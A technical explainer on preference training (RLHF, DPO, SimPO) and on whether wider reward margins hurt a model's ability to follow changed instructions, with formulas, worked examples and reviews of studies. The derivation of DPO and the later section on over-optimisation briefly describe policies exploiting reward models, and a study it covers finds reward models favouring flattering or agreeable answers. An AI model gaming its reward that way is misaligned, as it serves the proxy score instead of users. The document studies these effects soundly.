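# Whether larger reward margins make a model worse at following changed instructions

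## How preference training works and what an instruction change asks of it

Preference training is a stage, usually late, in making a language model, in which the model learns from comparisons. A person or program picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of that response relative to the other. Developers use it for qualities that are easier to recognise than to specify, such as helpfulness, tone or caution. Which response is better often depends on how the user wants the prompt answered.

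Suppose a user asks for tips on managing stress. Response A has two bullet points, one on sleep and one on exercise. Response B has the same two and a third, on talking to friends. Both are accurate and readable, so A is better if the prompt adds "use exactly two bullet points", and B is better if it adds "use exactly three bullet points". A developer trains a model on many comparisons like the first, and the model's score for A rises above its score for B. The developer tracks the reward margin, the difference between the two scores, and the preference accuracy, the share of pairs that the scores rank correctly. Can raising these numbers make the model worse at switching to B when the instruction changes from two bullet points to three?

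Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) begin *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* with nearly the same case. A prompt asks for a Chinese answer in exactly two bullet points, and a model writes a fluent, correct answer in three. That answer should be rejected under this prompt, but it could be preferred under another prompt whose constraints it meets. They call such outputs boundary failures.

### Request and instruction

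The request (X) is what the user asks for, such as tips on stress. The instruction (I) specifies how to answer it, such as the format, length, tone and degree of caution. The prompt (x) is the request and instruction together.

Some test sets and training sets make this division explicit. For the IFEval benchmark, described in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) added one to three instructions to each base prompt. A simple program can verify these instructions, which come from a list of 25 types, such as using an exact number of bullet points. They then rephrased the prompts, so it is often hard to see in the finished text where the request ends and the instructions begin. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a paper on training a reasoning model, has an item that asks for stress-management tips during a pandemic. A separate record lists the item's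 constraints, at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words, for a program to check. A response earns a reward of 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise.

Wanaskar, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Switchable LLM Alignment via CITA*, hold X fixed and vary I over ten types, including "concise", "empathetic", "conservative" and "safety first". Instructions like the last three change what a good answer contains as well as how it looks, so I is harder to separate from X than it is with bullet counts. Wang and colleagues do not separate the two. They write a whole new prompt to suit the failed response, so their comparisons may change more than the instruction.

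### From comparisons to scores

A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The labels are noisy. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to compare outputs for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model. The labellers who supplied the training data agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, so it makes sense to treat a label as evidence about which response is better rather than as a certainty.

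The usual way to do so is the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry set out in a 1952 *Biometrika* paper on paired comparisons, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* records. Each competitor, whether a sports team, a product or a response, has a score, and the chance that one beats another depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

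Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 2 gives about 0.88, and a gap of 5 gives about 0.99. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so comparisons can't determine the zero point. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set it by convention, shifting their scores so that the labellers' own demonstration answers averaged zero.

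Something has to supply the scores. In the older method that something is an explicit reward model, a separate trained network that takes in a prompt and a response and gives out one number. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a language model with 6 billion parameters by removing its final layer, the one that produces words, and training it to output a score. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. For each pair the training loss is

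−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the label. Widening the gap in the labelled direction lowers the loss.

The next stage trains the language model against these scores. Researchers call the model being trained a policy and write π(y | x) for the probability it gives to response y after prompt x. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (PPO, proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers first developed this technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang and colleagues trace it from Christiano and colleagues (2017) through the text-summarisation studies of Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Stiennon and colleagues (2020).

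A reward model only approximates the labellers' judgments, so a policy trained far enough to maximize its scores will produce responses that the reward model overrates. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward at each token (a word or piece of a word) for departing from the reference model, π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is called a KL anchor after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the responses that the policy produces. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

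### Deriving DPO

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, dispenses with both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The derivation starts from the same goal as RLHF. For each prompt, find the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) over responses from π − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ).

The positive number β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. This problem has an exact solution:

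π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

The optimal policy π_opt multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the score, then divides by Z(x) so that they add up to one. This policy is optimal because the objective can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π_opt ). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π_opt.

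Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since it sums over every possible response. DPO avoids the need by solving the formula for the score:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. It is therefore the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the model in training, π, in place of π_opt and inserting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a pair:

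−log σ( β log[ π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x) ] − β log[ π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) ] ).

The quantity β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) is the implicit reward, a score computed from the language model's own probabilities. Training normally starts from the reference model, so every implicit reward is initially zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls if either the chosen response gains probability relative to the reference or the rejected response loses it.

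In the loss, β sets how far the model's probabilities must move from the reference model's to produce a given implicit-reward gap. With β at 0.1, a gap of 2 requires the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one to grow by a factor of e^20, roughly 485 million, compared with the reference model. With β at 0.05, the exponent is 40. Small changes in token probabilities can produce factors this large because the probability of a long response is a product over hundreds of tokens. Still, a low β only weakly constrains the model to stay close to the reference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that a run on a 70-billion-parameter model collapsed with β at 0.05, and the model counted upwards or repeated itself at the end of its responses. The researchers raised β to 0.2 for that run and kept 0.05 for their others, so a value that is safe in one setting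 can fail in another.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint in DPO as implicit, imposed through the reference model. This constraint is limited because the DPO loss contains only the probabilities of the two responses in each pair, so no term directly measures how far the model has drifted on other responses. Wanaskar and colleagues add an explicit KL anchor, with its own weight λ, to the preference loss. They argue that a model that must follow many instructions needs this anchor, because updates for different instructions can interfere with each other and leave the model with a single response style that ignores them all.

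Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, prove that the optimal policy favours the chosen response only if the reference model did not favour the rejected one too strongly. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 100 times as likely as the chosen one, and training cuts this to 10 times. The implicit reward now ranks the pair correctly, because the chosen response has become relatively more likely, but the model would still produce the rejected response ten times as often. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO optimises an advantage relative to the reference model, which can differ from agreement with the labels. The algebra above still holds in such a case, but a correct order of scores no longer guarantees that the model favours the chosen response.

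### Opposite preferences under opposite instructions

In every formula so far, the score depends on the whole prompt x, which includes the instruction. The stress-tips request with "exactly two" is therefore a different x from the same request with "exactly three". A training set may label A as chosen under the first and B as chosen under the second without contradicting itself. Wang and colleagues make this point about their own data. Preferences hold between responses under a prompt, so a reversed label under a different prompt adds information about the same two responses. Together, the two comparisons form a crossed pair, which they call a "crossed anchor".

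DPO can also learn preferences that change with the instruction, even though it uses the language model as its own scorer. A theorem in *Direct Preference Optimization* shows that, under mild assumptions, for any reward function over prompts and responses there is a policy whose implicit reward matches it, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. To build such a policy for the bullet case, we can choose scores that put A ahead under the first instruction and B ahead under the second, and apply the formula for π_opt to each prompt separately. The KL anchor allows this too, since it compares the policy with the reference model prompt by prompt. If the reference model already adapts to bullet counts, the anchor helps preserve that.

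When both sides of the crossed pair are in the data, the loss penalises a failure to adapt. Suppose a model's score gap between A and B is the same number g under both instructions. Moving g away from 0 raises the loss on one side by more than it lowers it on the other, so the average loss is lowest at g = 0, where it is 0.69, no better than before training. A model with a gap of 2 in the right direction on each side has an average loss of about 0.13. This is Wanaskar and colleagues' argument that a policy which ignores the instruction cannot satisfy two opposed preferences.

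Without reversed pairs, every pair comes with "exactly two" or with another instruction that favours A, so a model can reach a low loss whether or not its scores depend on the instruction. The loss compares two responses under one prompt, and no comparison tests what the model would do under "exactly three". Its behaviour there depends on generalisation, meaning how an update made on some prompts carries over to others. Wang and colleagues suspect that it carries over badly. They reason that because all prompts share the same parameters, a coherent kind of response that appears in training only as rejected may score lower even under prompts where it would be right.

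InstructGPT's results count against any blanket claim that preference training makes models ignore instructions. The model followed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did. It also followed some instructions about computer code and in languages other than English, which were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had generalised the notion of following instructions. But InstructGPT was trained to imitate human-written answers before the preference training, so the comparison with GPT-3 cannot isolate the effect of the preference pairs.

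There are two possible explanations for why a model that has learned to favour A keeps favouring it after the instruction changes. The large margin itself may be the cause, because training has pushed the scores of A and B so far apart that a changed instruction can no longer reverse their order. Or the cause may be one-sided data, which rewards the same kind of response under nearly every instruction, while the margin only reflects how thoroughly the model has fitted that data. Stopping training early would not show which explanation is right, because the model would have both a smaller margin and less training on the one-sided pairs.

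## What reward margin and preference accuracy measure

Whether a large margin causes the trouble or only accompanies it, developers see it as a number in a training log, next to the preference accuracy. Both numbers start from the score gap on each pair. For pair i, with prompt xᵢ, the gap is

mᵢ = r(xᵢ, chosenᵢ) − r(xᵢ, rejectedᵢ).

A model's reward margin on a set of pairs is the average of these gaps. Its preference accuracy is the share of pairs whose gap is above zero. The scores can come from an explicit reward model or from the language model's implicit rewards. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap, not its size.

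Suppose one model's gaps on four pairs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and −0.2, and another model's gaps on the same pairs are 6, 8, 10 and −4. Both models are 75 per cent accurate, but their margins are 0.1 and 5. On the third pair, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap of 0.3 into a 57 per cent chance that a labeller prefers the chosen response, and the gap of 10 into a chance of more than 99.99 per cent.

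Margin and accuracy can also move in opposite directions, because a few easy pairs can account for most of the average margin. If more training changed the first model's gaps to 12, 2, −1 and −1, its margin would rise from 0.1 to 3 while its accuracy fell from 75 to 50 per cent.

### One model, several margins

The size of an implicit-reward margin also depends on how the developer defines the score. For the stress-tips request with "exactly two bullet points", suppose the chosen response, A, has 100 tokens and the rejected response, B, has 150. The reference model assigns log probabilities of −100 to A and −120 to B, and the trained model assigns −110 to A and −150 to B. With β at 0.1, DPO's implicit rewards are −1 for A and −3 for B, so the margin is 2.

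Computing the same scores with β at 0.05 halves the margin to 1, although the model hasn't changed. In a real run, β also affects how far the model moves during training, so the margins of two finished runs may not differ by the same factor. The margin depends just as much on the reference model. If the reference model had given A −100 and B −145, it would have favoured A by 45, more than the trained model's 40. At the original β, the margin would then be −0.5, and the pair would count as an error.

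Other methods drop the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed a score that uses only the trained model's log probability, averaged over the tokens of the response:

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log π(y | x),

where |y| is the number of tokens. Averaging stops long responses from scoring lower merely because they contain more tokens. In the example A averages −1.1 per token and B averages −1.0, so with β at 2 the margin is −0.2.

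| Score | Setting | Margin for the same trained model and pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | β = 0.1, reference gives −100 and −120 | 2.0 |
| DPO | β = 0.05, reference gives −100 and −120 | 1.0 |
| DPO | β = 0.1, reference gives −100 and −145 | −0.5 |
| SimPO | β = 2, no reference | −0.2 |

The margin is negative in two of the four rows, so accuracy also depends on the definition. In practice, different definitions often give conflicting rankings. Meng and colleagues trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts and responses rated by language models. In almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly, the chosen response had a lower average log probability than the rejected one.

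β is also hard to compare across methods. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use one β for whole responses and another for per-token averages. Multiplying the whole-response β by the average response length puts the two on the same scale, so 0.1 becomes 10 for responses averaging 100 tokens. They add that this conversion doesn't make the two methods keep the model equally close to its reference model.

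Explicit and implicit margins can even rank two responses in opposite orders. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair from SimPO's training data in which the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the language model's own score put the right answer 5.5 points ahead.

Huang and colleagues also show that whether a large margin makes a pair better for training depends on which margin is measured. Earlier work had found that training goes better on pairs with a large explicit margin, and also on pairs with a small implicit one. Huang and colleagues combined the two by subtracting the size of the implicit margin from the size of the explicit margin, which favours pairs that a reward model separates clearly and the language model does not yet. Training on the top 40 per cent of pairs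 by this measure beat training on a random 40 per cent by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 for the two models they tested. The ranking of the pairs also depends on β, with the explicit margin deciding it when β is very small and the implicit margin deciding it when β is very large.

### A growing margin with falling probabilities

In the worked example, training raised the DPO margin from 0 to 2 but made the model less likely to produce the preferred answer. The log probability of A, the chosen response, fell from −100 to −110, which made A about 22,000 times less likely, though its probability per token fell by only about 10 per cent. B, the rejected response, became about ten trillion times less likely.

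Researchers call this likelihood displacement. The DPO loss doesn't prevent it, because subtracting the same amount from both log probabilities leaves the gap unchanged. The lost probability must go to other responses, which might be harmless paraphrases of A or answers that no labeller has compared with anything.

In extreme cases, DPO's implicit rewards drift towards infinite size and even preferred responses often end up with a probability near zero, according to an analysis by Fisch and colleagues (2024) that Yang and colleagues cite. Such a run would look successful in a log that shows only margin and accuracy. Logging the log probability of the chosen responses as well would reveal the problem.

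### Why training keeps widening the gap

Once a pair is in the right order, accuracy has nothing more to gain from it, but the loss does. The loss on a pair with gap m is −log σ(m), and its slope is

−(1 − σ(m)).

The factor 1 − σ(m) is one minus the probability that the model gives to the label. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.12 at 2, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. It never reaches zero, so if nothing else changes, gradient descent keeps widening the margin, but each further unit takes about 2.7 times as many training steps as the one before.

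If labellers disagree about a pair, the loss is lowest at a finite margin. For example, if 80 of 100 people preferred A and all 100 labels were in the data, the loss would be lowest at a margin of log(80/20), about 1.4. Beyond that point, the loss on the 20 dissenting labels would rise faster than the loss on the other 80 would fall. But preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt, as Khorasani and colleagues note. With one label per pair, the data contain no disagreement about that pair, and a flexible enough model can rank every pair as labelled. When the pairs are separable in this way, each doubling of the model's scores lowers the loss, so no finite margin minimises it.

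Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, prove a version of this for a common way of making preference data. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, and a judge picks the best as the chosen response. The rejected response is either the worst or a random one of the others. If the judge ranks by a fixed underlying score, it prefers the better response every time it compares the same two. Minimising the loss then amounts to maximising the margin, and unless something bounds the learned scores, the optimal margin is infinite. In practice, training ends long before that, so the final margin partly reflects when the developer stopped.

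An implicit reward can rank a pair correctly while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability. Yang and colleagues show that the training push can fade before the policy makes the chosen response more likely. Suppose the reference model's log probability is 50 lower for the chosen response than for the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the implicit margin is already 5 when the policy gives the two responses equal probability, and the factor that scales the push is 0.007.

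Some methods strengthen the push by adding a target margin γ, which makes the loss −log σ(m − γ). At a gap of 2, the factor is 0.12 without a target and 0.38 with γ at 1.5, so the pair continues to affect training for longer. (IPO, a related method, instead penalises gaps above or below a finite target.) The target margin is a setting of the loss, while the reward margin is a result of training. Researchers can therefore vary the target on the same data to test how training for wider gaps affects the model.

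### Larger target margins and the quality of answers

Meng and colleagues ran this test with SimPO in 2024. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback at several values of γ and measured its accuracy on held-out pairs and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2. In that benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo acts as the judge and compares the model's answers to 805 questions with its own. A length-controlled version of the win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

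As the target margin γ increased, the model ranked held-out answers more accurately, but the win rate of its own answers rose at first and then fell. Raising γ from 0 to the value the researchers chose increased the length-controlled win rate from 16.8 to 21.5 per cent. For a Mistral model that had already had instruction training, the gain was much smaller, from 30.9 to 32.1 per cent.

Since only γ changed, the data cannot explain the decline. The sweep is therefore the clearest evidence that training for a wide margin can itself harm a model. It does not show that the wider margin caused the decline, because the average log probability of the chosen responses also fell as γ rose, and this likelihood displacement may have been the cause. Meng and colleagues suspect a trade-off between fitting the rewards accurately and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated.

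The effect of a target margin also depends on the learning rate. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, mainly study a form of reinforcement learning that rewards varied output, but they also trained a small model, Pythia-1B, with SimPO on a summarisation dataset. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO, they tried target margins from 0 to 2. Every run over-optimised, meaning that the summaries got worse as training went on, and the log probabilities dropped sharply. Larger targets made this worse. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO did much better and a suitable target helped. They ran each setting only once, on a weak model and an easy task, so the exact turning points mean little. Still, the same targets gave different results at different learning rates, which counts against any rule that a given margin is safe or harmful in itself.

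Their explanation is that a fixed target is the same for easy and hard pairs. In DPO, the reference model comes closer to setting a separate target for each pair. If it gives the chosen response a log probability 20 higher than the rejected one, the policy's gap must exceed 20 for the implicit margin to be positive.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) varies the target margin from pair to pair. Its labels record which of two preferences is stronger, for example that A beats B by more than C beats D. Training then uses the model's current reward gap on the weaker preference as the target for the stronger one. The paper tries two ways of pairing preferences. Iterative sampling matches every preference with two weaker ones, so all preferences appear equally often as the stronger side. Random sampling gives strong preferences more weight.

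The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with both versions and with ordinary DPO, using six random seeds. They used a separate reward model, UltraRM, to judge the answers against those of the DPO model.

| Training | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | – |
| DPO with a fixed target of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Iterative sampling | 80.0% | 57.8% |
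| Random sampling | 71.1% | 62.4% |

Iterative sampling produced by far the most accurate model, but random sampling produced the one that wrote the best answers, despite being no more accurate than DPO. The models ranked in the same order on AlpacaEval 2, with length-controlled win rates of 14.2 per cent for random sampling, 12.3 for iterative sampling and 11.7 for DPO. Chittepu and colleagues found that iterative sampling had gained accuracy on weak preferences and lost some on strong ones. Getting a near tie right counts as much towards accuracy as getting a clear difference right, but it probably improves the answers less.

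They also replaced the strength labels with effectively random ones. The iterative version's accuracy rose slightly, while both versions' win rates fell. The iterative version's nine-point advantage over DPO may therefore come mostly from the mix of pairs it trained on, rather than from information about preferences.

The advantage also did not carry over to every other test. On RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs sorted by type, the iterative version beat DPO by 12 points on chat but trailed it by 6 on reasoning. Accuracy therefore depends on which pairs are tested. These results don't show that higher accuracy makes answers worse, since the iterative version still beat DPO more often than not, and a fixed target of 1 gave a modest gain in win rate with no change in accuracy.

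Khorasani and colleagues also tested a fixed-margin version of DPO, in which a set rule raises the target margin when human judges preferred one answer more strongly. They trained two Llama models on the HelpSteer3 dataset and had a reward model compare the answers with those of ordinary DPO on sets of 400 and 800 prompts. The model with 1 billion parameters won 50.5 and 50.6 per cent of the time, which is no clear gain. The model with 8 billion won 58.1 and 54.8 per cent, but its gain in average reward on the larger set was too small to distinguish from zero. Each result comes from a single training run.

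Besides adding a margin, the best method averaged over tokens and divided the difference between the gap and its target by a learned number for each prompt, which softens or sharpens the loss. The 8-billion model then won 68.0 and 65.3 per cent of comparisons with DPO. Fixing the learned number at 1 left the targets unchanged but lowered the win rates to 62.0 and 56.6 per cent.

### The case for large margins

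Large gaps are desirable in theory because a model needs less data to learn the order of responses whose true scores lie far apart. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, starts from the fact that a larger gap leaves more room for error. A model can misjudge a true gap of 2 by almost 2 and still rank the two responses correctly, but an error of 0.2 can reverse them if the true gap is only 0.1.

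One experiment tested this with 16 artificial items and a small neural network that defined their true scores. One version kept the original scores, and the other kept their order but spaced them evenly, which makes the smallest gap as large as possible. With few training comparisons, the network that learned from evenly spaced scores was substantially more accurate, especially on pairs whose scores had originally been close. The difference shrank with more data.

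The size of the gaps is only half of their account. The other half is connectivity, a measure of how well the training comparisons cover the comparisons that matter in the test. To compute it, consider any two scoring functions, f and g. Take the average squared difference between their gaps on the training pairs and divide it by how much f and g differ on the test distribution. Connectivity is the lowest value this ratio can take. It is low when two functions can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree in the test. The guaranteed accuracy has the form

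accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k) − D · C / (k² · connectivity),

for the best choice of k, where D is a constant and C shrinks as the amount of data grows.

Real datasets show why both parts matter. The researchers trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different preference dataset, and tested them on UltraFeedback prompts.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
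|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Ranking the datasets by reward margin alone would have put them in the wrong order. SHP gave the smallest margin but the second-best accuracy. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF gave larger margins, but they focus on safety, so they cover fewer of the comparisons in a general test.

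In best-of-N data, a larger N widens the gaps between the scores to be learned but reduces connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues show that the gaps grow in proportion to N. Apart from a bounded term, the gap between responses y and y′ is N · log( F(y) / F(y′) ), where F is the share of the original model's responses that score no higher. If y is at the 90th percentile and y′ at the 45th, this is about 1.4 when N is 2 and about 11 when N is 16. But as N grows, the chosen response is nearly always one of the very best, so the data contain fewer comparisons between middling responses and connectivity falls, potentially exponentially.

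Which effect is larger depends on the amount of data. In their synthetic experiments, large N gave higher accuracy when comparisons were scarce, but with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. On UltraFeedback prompts, large N also helped most when there was little data, and 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 did as well as 8,192 with N = 2. But small N never became more accurate than large N on these prompts. The researchers suggest that coverage mattered less there because the test pairs were not spread evenly over all possible responses.

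Large gaps can also help at the next stage, when a policy learns from a reward model. Pukdee and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues (2025) for the finding that a language model learns more effectively from rewards with high variance. Variance and margin are closely related, because the average squared gap between two responses drawn independently from the policy is twice the variance of the reward. The formula for the optimal policy suggests why large gaps help. With β at 0.1, a reward difference of 0.01 between two responses changes their odds by a factor of about 1.1, while a difference of 1 changes them by about 22,000. A reward model could therefore rank every pair correctly but, if the gaps were tiny, give the policy almost nothing to learn from.

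These arguments concern gaps in the scores a model is supposed to learn, or in the rewards used to train a policy. They don't imply that a DPO run improves as its implicit margin grows. Longer training widens the model's gaps without changing the true gaps, and it doesn't add comparisons missing from the data.

### Where the instruction stays the same

Almost none of this evidence involves a change of instruction. AlpacaEval 2 compares two models' answers to the same unchanged question. The held-out pairs from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3 come from the same sources as the training pairs. None of the target-margin experiments rescores a pair of responses under a prompt that should reverse the preference. A model that favoured two-bullet answers under every instruction could do well on all these tests if few of the prompts asked for three bullets.

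We would learn little about such a model from a high margin. Suppose a scoring function f favours A under "exactly two" and B under "exactly three", while another, g, favours A under both. If every training pair comes with "exactly two", f and g can agree on all of them. Connectivity to a test that includes "exactly three" is then zero, so the formula guarantees nothing about accuracy on that test, however large the margin.

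The synthetic experiments are a partial exception. Pukdee and colleagues used the same 16 items as prompts and as responses, and scored each response by its true similarity to the prompt. Each item is most similar to itself, so the ranking of any two responses reverses when the prompt changes from one to the other. Larger gaps helped the network learn these opposed preferences. But its training data used all 16 prompts equally often, whereas one-sided data would have left out the prompts that reverse the ranking.

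## How a margin can grow without the instruction being read

A model can reach a high margin on one-sided data either by following the bullet count in the prompt or by simply favouring two bullet points. To tell which, a developer has to score the same two responses again under the opposite instruction.

### The common part and the instruction-dependent part

Take the stress-tips crossed pair, in which responses A and B to one request, X, appear under two opposed instructions. Instruction a, "exactly two", makes A better, and instruction b, "exactly three", makes B better. The score gaps are

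d_a = r(X, a, A) − r(X, a, B)

d_b = r(X, b, A) − r(X, b, B).

Both are A's score minus B's, so a scorer that gets both sides right has a positive d_a and a negative d_b. Now take half their sum and half their difference:

c = (d_a + d_b) / 2

t = (d_a − d_b) / 2.

The common part, c, is A's average lead over B across the two instructions. The instruction-dependent part, t, is how far each gap is from that average. The original gaps are therefore d_a = c + t and d_b = c − t.

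The correct-direction margin is the score of the right response minus the score of the wrong one. Under instruction a, this is d_a, or t + c. Under instruction b, B is the right response, so the margin is −d_b, or t − c. Both margins are positive only if t is greater than the absolute value of c. For example, if c is 3 and t is 1, the margins are 4 and −2. A's lead shrinks from 4 to 2 when the instruction changes, so this model does respond to the instruction, but not enough to score B above A.

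A scorer that ignores the instruction has the same gap under both instructions, so t is 0 and the margins are c and −c. It gets one side right and the other wrong, so its accuracy over the two sides stays at 50 per cent however large c becomes.

The average of the two correct-direction margins is t, so a margin averaged over both sides of crossed pairs measures how much the scores depend on the instruction. A margin computed on the usual side alone is t + c, and the size of c can't be determined from that sum. These values apply only to the instructions tested, so a model could have a large t for bullet counts and a t near zero for tone.

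### Two runs with the same training log

Suppose a developer has four crossed pairs and trains only on the usual side of each. Before training, the margins on the usual side are 0.7, 0.5, −0.2 and 0.8, and the margins on the reversed side are 0.3, 0.3, 1.0 and −0.2. The developer tries two training methods, and both raise every usual-side margin by 2.5. The first adds 2 to c and 0.5 to t, and the second adds 0.5 to c and 2 to t.

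| Model | Average c | Average t | Usual-side margin | Usual-side accuracy | Reversed-side margin | Reversed-side accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 75% | 0.35 | 75% |
| Run 1 | 2.05 | 0.90 | 2.95 | 100% | −1.15 | 0% |
| Run 2 | 0.55 | 2.40 | 2.95 | 100% | 1.85 | 100% |

The training logs of the two runs would look identical, with the margin rising from 0.45 to 2.95 and accuracy from 75 to 100 per cent. But the model in run 1 ends up getting every reversed preference wrong, while in run 2 switching improves as the margin grows. In run 1, t more than doubled, so the model became more sensitive to the instruction, but it still got worse at switching because c grew faster.

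The size of the margin doesn't determine the damage here. If c and t grew steadily during run 1, two of the reversed preferences would already fail a fifth of the way through, with an average usual-side margin of only 0.95. At the same margin in run 2, the reversed side would have improved.

The reversed-side margin falls whenever c grows by more than t. If training under a did not change the scores under b, d_b would stay the same, c and t would grow equally, and the reversed-side margin would not change. So one-sided training lowers this margin only if raising A above B under "exactly two" also raises A relative to B under "exactly three".

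### The argument for over-specialisation

Over-specialisation means favouring one kind of response under all instructions because training rewarded it under most of them. The argument that preference training causes it has four premises:

- Preference data mostly favour one kind of response.
- A feature of the responses themselves, such as length or the number of bullet points, separates the chosen ones from the rejected ones.
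- The loss rewards any separation, whatever produces it.
- All prompts share the same parameters, so a preference learned under common instructions carries over to rare ones.

Real preference data do favour some kinds of response over others, though often only mildly. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection of preference datasets behind many open reward models. Annotators chose the response with list formatting 65.5 per cent of the time when the other had none, and the response with heavy jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when the other had none. A scorer whose only input was whether a response contained a list would minimise its loss with a gap of log(65.5/34.5), about 0.64. A preference of this size justifies only a small common part, but there is no such limit when one kind of response always loses in the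 data.

Counting features may understate how one-sided the data are for any particular pair of responses. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that there are far more possible responses than any dataset can contain, so different examples typically contain different responses. Even a dataset with a balanced mix of lists and prose will therefore rarely include the same pair of list and prose answers with opposite labels.

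To test whether models rely on such features, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. GPT-4o then rewrote each exaggerated answer without the feature, so that it had rewritten both versions. Models preferred the list version 89.5 per cent of the time and the longer version 60.1 per cent. Across the five features, the correlation between a feature and preferences was 0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for humans.

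These results support the premise about shared features, but a strong preference for a feature isn't always a mistake. People mostly preferred the lists too, and reward models differed from the human majority on only about 15 per cent of those pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The test also kept the prompt fixed, so it cannot show whether a model that scores lists higher would stop doing so when a user asks for prose.

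Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the exaggerated answer was the rejected one. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and the gap between how often models and people favoured the exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Performance on RewardBench hardly changed. This is evidence that the mix of training pairs affects how much a model relies on a feature. But the added pairs penalise the feature regardless of the instruction, so they train the model to reduce c but not to increase t.

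On a one-sided pair the loss is −log σ(t + c), which falls by the same amount whether t or c grows by a given amount. Reversed pairs favour using the instruction, but a few of them do so only weakly. Suppose 90 per cent of the training pairs come from the usual side and 10 per cent from the reversed side. A scorer that ignores the instruction reaches its lowest loss at c = log(90/10), about 2.2, where it ranks every usual pair correctly and every reversed pair incorrectly. Using the instruction could lower the loss further, but it would improve accuracy only on the reversed 10 per cent.

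*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested how well reward models choose between solutions to mathematics problems when they can't see the problem. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked the best. For a Qwen model, picking from 16 solutions raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4 to 66.5 per cent. When the researchers deleted the problem from the reward model's input, accuracy was still 66.1 per cent, so most of the gain remained.

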